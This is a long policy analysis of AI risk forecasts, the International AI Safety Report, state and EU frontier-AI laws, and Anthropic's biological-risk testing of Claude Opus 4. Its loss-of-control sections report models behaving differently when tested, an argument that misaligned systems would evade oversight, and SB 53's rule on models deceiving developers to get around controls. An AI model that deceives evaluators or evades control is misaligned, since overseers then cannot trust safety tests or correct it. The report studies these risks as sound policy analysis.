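In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many topics. By mid-2025 events had resolved 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, and overall the two groups did equally well, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI actually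 reached:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, less than a month before Sacks's post. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for the median expert. The superforecasters were less worried than the experts, but they had also been less accurate about AI progress. Their extinction estimate could still be right, since people may keep control of AI even if it improves faster than the superforecasters expected.

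A more recent survey checked the predictions of people close to the group Sacks was criticising. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the 421 forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Around the end of 2024 they predicted what AI would do in 2025, and they did not consistently overestimate it. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated the best score on a coding benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual) and underestimated it on Cybench, which tests hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

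The survey's forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

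One of the forecasters' errors fits poorly with Sacks's theory about donors. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. If donors had spent a billion dollars on a campaign of fear, it had not yet made AI a priority for voters.

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared their scenario's measurable predictions with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the pace they had described. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than they predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

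The 65% figure depends on how the forecasters combined their results. Seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged the categories instead of the individual predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters also found an error in a graph they had published. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the mistaken curve, but it was on schedule against a corrected one, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The forecasters were grading their own work and could have been lenient, but they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and used the lower average as their headline figure.

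At 65% of the scenario's pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because computing power and staff numbers were expected to grow more slowly, that window moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A later update by the AI Futures Project, in 2026, estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027. In the scenario, the Chinese government had merged its AI developers into one national project by mid-2026. This did not happen, which the update records as a clear miss.

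Kokotajlo had a good record before this. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the next five years, and his co-author Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he got nearly all of it right. Alexander admits some errors, including a prediction that American controls on chip exports would come in mid-2024, when they actually came in late 2022. One success by one forecaster could partly be luck, and Alexander may be judging a friend generously.

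### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The take-off that Sacks dismissed depends on AI doing AI research, so the most relevant question is whether that has begun. AI companies say it has, at least for coding. Anthropic asked its staff how much faster AI made them. In September 2025 the median answer among 30 heavy users was 1.25 times, and in April 2026 the average was four times. The AI Futures Project suspects employees overestimate the effect, but argues that a constant bias could not explain such a steep rise.

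There is reason to doubt such surveys. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them faster. A later METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

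A gain in coding is also larger than the gain in research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole job becomes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 4) = 1.6

times as fast, and researchers may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. The half is an assumption, but 1.6 is close to a private estimate of 1.7 for all labour in AI research that the AI Futures Project cites from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *AI 2027* had put the speed-up in AI software research at 1.9 times by the end of 2026.

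Choosing which experiments are worth running may matter more than coding them, and the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt that agents can choose well. However, the AI Futures Project reports early results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing between research ideas, on tasks with checkable answers.

If AI were already making research much faster, models should be improving faster too. The AI Futures Project put the best score on Epoch AI's index at 161 in mid-2026, about 11 points above GPT-5's a year earlier, and treated 15 points a year as the current trend. Neither rate looks like a take-off in progress. But the index can show a take-off only after a company releases the resulting models, and a company with a sudden lead might keep them to itself for a while.

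## The International AI Safety Report and national governments

Officials who distrusted forecasts such as *AI 2027* had another source on severe risk in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews published research and makes no forecast of its own. The United States and other countries had agreed at Bletchley to support the report, and the British government published it on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office.

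### How Bengio and his colleagues worked

As host of the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead the report. UK AISI shared the secretariat with Mila, his research institute in Montreal. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. Bengio chose the writers and made the final decisions on scope and wording. He had to identify where experts agreed, present their disagreements objectively and acknowledge the limits of the evidence, and he could not recommend policies.

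Governments had a much smaller role. Each nominated one person to an advisory panel that commented on drafts, and Bengio decided where the panel could not agree. A member who still objected could ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), has an appendix headed "Differing views", in which Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, called the tone "excessively negative". Seoighe was still on the panel for the full report, which has no such appendix, perhaps because the revisions satisfied him.

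Ministers compared the project to the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, in the UK government's launch press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The comparison is generous, because governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown it later. Governments backed Bengio's report by nominating an adviser, which did not require them to accept any of its findings.

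The report's contributors disagreed about severe risk. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, published "AI as Normal Technology" less than three months after the report. The other advisers included Daron Acemoglu, who is sceptical about AI and growth, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for their warnings about loss of control. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. The UK government wrote on its *International AI Safety Report 2025* page that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content. That is fair about the final decisions but a little strong, because the same page thanks industry for valuable input.

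Bengio and his colleagues considered only evidence published before 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and science. Bengio added a note saying that AI had become more capable since the experts finished writing, and that nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

### Biological and cyber attacks

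The experts' evidence on biological weapons had become more worrying during 2024, mainly because of tests that OpenAI ran on its o1 model. Evaluators rated o1's plans for reproducing known biological threats above plans by people with a relevant PhD 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4's. OpenAI raised its rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium.

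Bengio and his colleagues qualified these results in several ways. OpenAI had not measured how much o1 would help a novice, and nobody had published a test of whether novices succeed at laboratory work with a model's guidance. The instructions often left out safety information, so anyone following them might have an accident before they succeeded. Much of the research on attackers and the difficulties they face is classified. The experts concluded that rapid progress made large-scale risks from future models "increasingly hard to rule out", which does not mean that they expected an attack.

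The International AI Safety Report described the risk of cyber attacks as growing but "currently limited". In tests drawn from a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research funder, o1 found 79% of the software vulnerabilities, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, had found 21%. Yet on the Cybench benchmark, models without guidance solved none of the tasks that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Such results can overstate a model's ability, because it may have seen the same code in training. They can also understate the risk, because a benchmark counts a near miss as a failure even though a moderately skilled person could often finish the attack.

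Better hacking tools also help the people defending a network. The experts thought attackers would gain the advantage only if AI automated the work of attacking but not the corresponding defence, or if attackers had the best models and some defenders did not. They gave hospitals as an example of defenders who might fall behind, because hospitals have small security budgets and old, complicated networks. The experts did not predict which side would benefit overall.

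### Loss of control

The contributors disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI in the next several years. They could not rule out systems gaining the necessary abilities in that time if AI advanced extremely rapidly, but they thought this unlikely at any slower pace. Their assessment therefore depends on how fast AI advances, which is also where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027*.

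The International AI Safety Report listed ten abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, including deception, persuasion, copying itself, hacking and developing other AI. Tests of OpenAI's o1 had found rudimentary versions of several. Nobody knew which combination would be enough to undermine control, partly because that also depends on what people let the system use and how closely they watch it.

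Some researchers have a mathematical argument that a system with these abilities might use them against people. Most goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so a very capable system that had acquired the wrong goal would usually have a reason to avoid oversight. Bengio and his colleagues took this argument seriously but found gaps in it. Some of the mathematical models behind it assume that a system is equally likely to learn any possible lesson from its training, which is false. They also rely on an AI system's goals, which researchers cannot directly observe in a general-purpose model.

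The International AI Safety Report found mixed evidence on whether misalignment would become easier or harder to prevent as systems improved. People find it harder to judge a system's work when its tasks are complicated, but AI can help them. The report's experts particularly wanted evidence from independent testers, because companies have a financial interest in the results of testing their own models. They called the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma" and left that choice to governments.

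### Jobs

The labour findings are less alarming, and they overlap with the growth projections that British ministers were quoting. One study estimated that existing AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Customer service agents were 14% more productive on average with AI, and programmers completed one coding task 55.8% faster. Four months after ChatGPT came out, it had reduced the number of writing jobs posted on one online marketplace by 2%, and freelance writers' monthly earnings there had fallen by 5.2%.

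Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. Many thought new jobs could offset some or all of the losses. Vance's assurance in Paris that AI would never replace human beings was much firmer than anything the experts wrote. Mass unemployment would be a severe social harm, though it is not a catastrophic risk as defined here.

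### What the report leaves out, and objections to it

Bengio and his colleagues did not estimate the probability of a biological attack, a major cyber attack or loss of control. They wrote that AI lacks the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. Officials therefore could not get a number for the likelihood of catastrophe from the report, even to show that it was negligible.

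The report also leaves out much of what governments were weighing, including the benefits of AI, military uses, and the effect of regulation on how fast companies develop and adopt the technology. Kyle said in the launch press release that the report would give decision-makers the evidence they needed "to seize the opportunities of AI", but it contains very little evidence about those opportunities. Someone could accept every finding in it and still think, as Cruz did, that state laws cost too much.

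Seoighe's complaint about the interim version is the clearest objection that the report overemphasises the danger. A limited search found no published complaint that it gave severe risks too little space, though this is weak evidence that nobody made one. According to the contents list, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks and loss of control take up about 26 of the roughly 95 pages on risks. Loss of control has ten pages, one fewer than environmental damage, which includes energy and water use. The other risk pages cover subjects such as privacy, copyright, bias and fake content, which are already causing problems or disputes. Readers who think loss of control is speculative may consider ten pages too many, while those who think it could end in human extinction can fairly ask why it got less space than environmental damage.

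Dividing the report's pages differently would not have settled much, because the main uncertainty, which the experts reported openly, is how fast AI will improve.

### The Paris summit

Bengio and his colleagues timed the report for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In the foreword, Kyle and Chappaz called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", a phrase Starmer had used two weeks earlier when he accepted Clifford's plan. They also wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

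The experts' findings seem to have had little effect on the Paris summit. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, told a seminar soon afterwards that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris and that this "didn't happen" (Knott, in *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*). This is one observer's judgement on a slide, and the British government recorded that the report was presented at the summit. But governments concentrated on other subjects in the final statement.

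The Paris AI summit statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Safety is one of seven aims in the statement, whose signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published also emphasises digital divides and the United Nations' development goals.

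Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit statement, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. France, China and India signed, but Britain and the United States did not. A British spokesperson objected that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The first objection is vague. The second suggests that Britain wanted more about severe risks, or at least those involving hostile states and criminals, which fits Kyle's decision to rename UK AISI three days later. The limit to civil uses cannot fully explain the complaint, since earlier summits had the same limit.

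The American government did not immediately give a reason for its refusal. CSIS reported that it disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. These reported objections were to the political language, whereas Britain complained partly that the text did too little on security. Neither government claimed that the evidence on AI risk was wrong.

France signed. Its president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit he favoured cutting red tape but thought some regulation was necessary for trust, DW reported.

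### Cited, ignored or contested

The table shows whether the main British and American policy texts of the year, along with the French minister's foreword, cited, ignored or contested the report. The classification is based on the texts' wording and footnotes, not on a full search of parliamentary debates or congressional hearings, so "ignored" describes a document and not a whole government.

| Text | Treatment | Grounds |
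|---|---|---|
| Britain, Clifford's plan, January | Ignored the interim version | None of its 19 footnotes concerns severe risk |
| France, Chappaz's foreword with Kyle, January | Endorsed | Calls the report a landmark |
| Britain, press release renaming UK AISI, February | Ignored | Lists dangers from misuse without a source |
| Britain, Kyle's statement to Parliament, February | Cited | Uses it for dangers "from the models themselves" |
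| United States, Vance's speech, February | Ignored | Does not mention it |
| United States, Action Plan, July | Ignored | None of its 30 footnotes cites it |
| United States, leaked draft order, November | Contested the danger but ignored the report | Calls catastrophic risk speculative, with no reference to the evidence |
| United States, signed order, December | Ignored | Cites no research on risk |

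The American Action Plan's footnotes may understate the influence of the International AI Safety Report, because the plan warns about cyber attacks, pathogens and poorly understood models, all prominent subjects in the report. But Trump's advisers may have relied on officials at the Commerce Department or in the intelligence agencies for these warnings instead.

The administration knew about the project. The British government updated its list of Bengio's advisory panel on 4 July 2025, 19 days before the Action Plan came out. The list includes Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Commerce Department who had replaced Saif Khan, the American nominee under Biden. According to the list, panel members were to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

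Some governments did promote the report. The Australian government put it on its website under the title *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). Canada nominated its chief science adviser, India a professor in Madras and Japan an executive at Sony. A limited search found no policy paper from Canada, France, India or Japan that cites the report, but such papers may exist, particularly in Japanese or French. The nominations are much weaker evidence of influence than a citation would be, because governments made them before the findings existed.

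No national text in the table disputes a specific finding of the International AI Safety Report. This is the most informative result, because officials who wanted to argue that catastrophic risk was exaggerated had a long report to respond to, and it already described the doubts about that risk. The use of the report by the European Union and American states is a separate matter.

### The 2025 updates and the second report

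By autumn the experts had concluded that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. A first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) therefore appeared on 15 October, covering new capabilities and their implications for risk. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback on this update. A second followed on 25 November, covering technical safeguards and how companies manage risk, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Both came too late to inform the American Action Plan, but the first had been out for nearly two months when Trump signed his December order against state laws.

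Bengio and more than 100 experts released the second full report on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India that month, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced. They found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. AI systems now matched or beat experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, such as troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. They also found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI in attacks, whereas a year earlier they had mainly described state groups exploring it.

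The International AI Safety Report also found that some models behaved differently when they were being tested, and their written reasoning suggested that this was not a coincidence. A good score on a safety test therefore became weaker evidence that a model was safe. Companies had meanwhile done more to explain their precautions. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, though these varied in the risks they covered.

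Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but declined to sign the final version. In 2026, 29 countries nominated panel members, one fewer than the year before. The report's contributors no longer include Khan or Warren, but China's nominee, Yi Zeng, is still listed.

The Commerce Department did not explain the decision when asked. The administration may have objected to something in the text, or it may have wanted to avoid another international agreement, since it had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January. Officials have not identified any finding they dispute. American academics, including Acemoglu, Russell and Narayanan, contributed as before.

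## Use of the report in California, New York and the European Union

Before the American government declined to sign the second *International AI Safety Report*, legislators in California and New York had used the first to argue for rules on frontier models, and Bengio had helped write European rules. Not every citation changed what a law requires. A source probably shaped a provision if the provision came later, matches something specific in the source and has no earlier origin.

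### The California working group

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required safety protocols, shutdown mechanisms and outside audits for the largest AI models, and barred the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster, but he objected to a law written without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

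He then asked three people to supply the analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the panel was unlikely to have been chosen to vindicate Wiener. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. In it, they wrote that they "build directly upon" Bengio's report.

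They adopted the report's account of what AI could do, its division of risks by strength of evidence, and Bengio's "evidence dilemma". The report found clear evidence for scams, bias and privacy violations, and unclear but growing evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control.

Rishi Bommasani, Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song contributed to both reports, and Bengio and Narayanan commented on the Californian draft. Because of this overlap, California's endorsement is weak confirmation that the international experts interpreted the evidence correctly.

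Bommasani and his colleagues added newer evidence, most of it from the developers' publications. OpenAI had written that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning level for cyber attacks. Some of this came out after the group's March draft, and the final version argues that the evidence had grown even in the three months between the two versions.

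### What the group said about uncertainty

Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should not limit evidence to harms that have already happened, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Where observation is impossible, they recommended simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies.

Bommasani and his colleagues mainly drew comparisons with the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Researchers had warned about weak computer security years before 1988, when a student's program spread out of his control and infected 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying to make the science look unsettled. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections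 speculative. Bommasani's group concluded that governments should make companies disclose what they know about risks and have outsiders check it.

The California working group chose examples in which the warnings proved right, which makes early action look wiser than it would in a fair sample. The American restrictions on encryption, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, would have been a counterexample. Commenters on the draft also objected that AI companies, unlike the tobacco industry, already publish safety tests. The group replied in the final version that it was not attributing the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies.

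The argument is stronger for the policies the group favoured. Disclosure is a small burden if the danger turns out to be small, and it produces evidence that would justify stricter or looser rules later. But the group did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and disclosure lowers the risk only if somebody acts on what a company reveals. The group also took no position on any bill.

### From the working group to SB 53

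Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In the spring it covered only a public computing cluster called CalCompute and whistleblower protections, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. In July, after the working group's report, Wiener rewrote the bill to add published safety protocols and incident reports.

The timing suggests that the report influenced the bill but doesn't prove it. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, so Wiener did not need the working group to suggest them. The July version also came a week after the US Senate rejected the moratorium that would have blocked such a law.

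As enacted, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, limits this to incidents in which a model does one of three things:

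- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information available in much the same form from sources other than an AI model. This exemption follows Bengio's idea of marginal risk, which the working group had also recommended. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the exemption among changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents, so it may not have come from the working group's recommendation.

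Developers above both the law's thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

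The table compares the working group's advice with the law.

| The working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks, safeguards and test results | Adopted for large developers |
| Have independent evaluators check developers' claims | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits | Not adopted |
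| Consider protecting whistleblowers beyond the company's own staff | Covers employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public | Adopted |
| Avoid thresholds based only on computing power or on a company's general size | Combines computing power with revenue |
| Keep thresholds easy to change | A state department recommends changes each year, and legislators decide |

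The law's incident scheme closely follows the group's mixed design, making it the clearest case of a recommendation that shaped a provision. For thresholds, legislators mostly used the kinds of measure the group had warned about. The group preferred measures of a model's risk or its effect on society, though it admitted that these were hard to apply. Legislators also dropped the independent audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

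They also narrowed the incidents covered, mostly to those that cause actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, might therefore not have qualified. An important exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls the rule on deceptive behaviour a world first. The rule brings misalignment, which neither national plan mentioned, into state law.

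The law drew on Bengio's report only indirectly, through the working group. The legislature's findings name the group and refer to "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", almost the same list that the group had taken from Bengio. The list explains why the legislature acted, but it creates no duty. In a statement that the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) reprinted, Wiener's office slightly changed the list's meaning by writing of "growing evidence" for these risks and leaving out the word "unclear".

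The working group probably had its largest effect on Newsom. He had vetoed an earlier bill for lacking analysis, and the sponsors of SB 53 could match its main provisions to advice from people he had chosen. He signed SB 53 on 29 September. It requires much less than the vetoed bill, so the evidence may have made a law possible partly by supporting milder requirements.

### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, cited the *International AI Safety Report* directly. In a New York State Senate release, they quoted its list of possible harms, including biological attacks and loss of control, and added OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. They wrote that Bengio's panel had warned of what "near-future AI systems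 may result in". That wording leaves out the view of some of the panel's experts that such harms were decades away.

The sponsors used the same quotation in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), their statement of 19 December. By then, the law was about to change considerably. The legislature had passed a strict version in June:

- It used the test of $100 million in training costs instead of a revenue test, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's summary.
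- It prohibited the release of models that posed a risk of critical harm, as summarised in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).
- Reportable incidents included events that gave clear evidence of an increased risk, even if they did no critical harm, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article. California's law does not ban releasing dangerous models, sets far lower fines, and applies a revenue test, which New York has since adopted. The sponsors' quotation from Bengio supported having some law, but it fit a law that could stop a release as well as one that mainly requires disclosure.

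### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the safety part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Bengio chaired their working group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, an adviser on his report, chaired the group on companies' internal governance, and Anka Reuel, who helped write the California report, was a vice-chair. The experts spent nine months on the work, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The final code came out on 10 July 2025.

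Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET explains that regulators presume that a company that signs and follows it complies with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the act has required providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The code names four systemic risks that every provider of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. All four appear in Bengio's report, but a limited search found no citation of the report in the code. European governments and legislators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, before even the interim report, so Bengio's findings cannot explain why Europe regulates these models. They may have affected how the drafters filled in the details. That is likely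 because Bengio belonged to both groups, but for the same reason the code would probably have resembled the report without anyone citing it.

One principle in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further than the American laws in dealing with uncertainty. Signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art safety methods unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, so doubt about a danger is a reason for more careful work. California lets each company choose its own precautions, provided that it publishes and follows them. However, Californians can read at least a redacted version of these safety plans, while European providers disclose theirs privately to a regulator.

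### Illinois and the federal government

A limited search found official use of Bengio's report in 2025 in only two states, California and New York. Illinois legislators were considering a bill on frontier models that year but did not pass one until May 2026, when the House approved SB 315 by 110 votes to 0.

By then, supporters of the Illinois bill relied mainly on newer evidence. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had also sponsored SB 53, testified that three leading companies had found that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that there had been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and that someone had used AI to attack a town's water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker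 signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The utility attack is relevant to the law, but a shooting that a chatbot merely inspired would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, on which Illinois modelled its own.

Illinois requires the annual independent audits that California had dropped, which brings it closer to the working group's advice on outside checks. Most of the law's duties, including the audits, begin in January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. TechNet, an industry group, objected that without national standards auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). This is a serious difficulty, which commenters on California's draft had also raised. Didech replied that small specialist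 firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

Trump's order of December 2025 had not stopped Illinois from regulating frontier AI, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* called federal legislation unlikely in the near term. A later Trump order set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states, which state legislators estimated make up about 40% of the American AI market.

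SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of the state's rules, provided that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

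## Developers' findings on biological and cyber risk

In 2025, developers wrote about biological weapons more cautiously than Wisor's testimony in Illinois suggests. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that its model gave novices real help, and OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of such help. Both companies added precautions despite this uncertainty.

### How the thresholds work

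A developer first describes who might cause severe harm and which steps a model could make easier for them. It then chooses a level of ability that would call for stronger precautions and tests each new frontier model against it before release. Anthropic does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI use similar biological thresholds. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. For many tests, both companies use a version of the model without refusal training, since refusals would hide its capabilities.

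A company can still sell a model that crosses a threshold, but it commits to adding safeguards first, and it decides whether they are good enough. At Anthropic, one team runs the tests, another criticises the results, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company must also apply the higher standard if it cannot yet show that a model is far enough below the threshold.

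ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the standard Anthropic requires for models that reach its biological threshold. Under it, separate programs read what users type and what the model writes, and block detailed help with weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without those programs. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as the weights. Anthropic designed the standard to withstand sophisticated criminals or terrorists. It did not promise to prevent every jailbreak, and concentrated on universal ones, which reliably draw long sequences of weapons advice out of a model.

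American law did not require any of this in 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post written shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, described such plans as voluntary.

### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun preparing the standard because it expected models to need it soon.

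Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a planning exercise, the test closest to the feared attack. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63%.

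Anthropic had judged that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold gain would add significant risk. The result was just inside the acceptable range. A score of 70% would have reached 2.8 times, and Anthropic reported a margin of error of 13 points either way. The fivefold threshold was an odd choice, because a group that scores 25% unaided can improve at most fourfold.

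Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as a sign that the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and short of the 27 that Anthropic would have found worrying. When testers asked models to design DNA fragments that could get past suppliers' screening, no model produced a design that both worked and escaped detection. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

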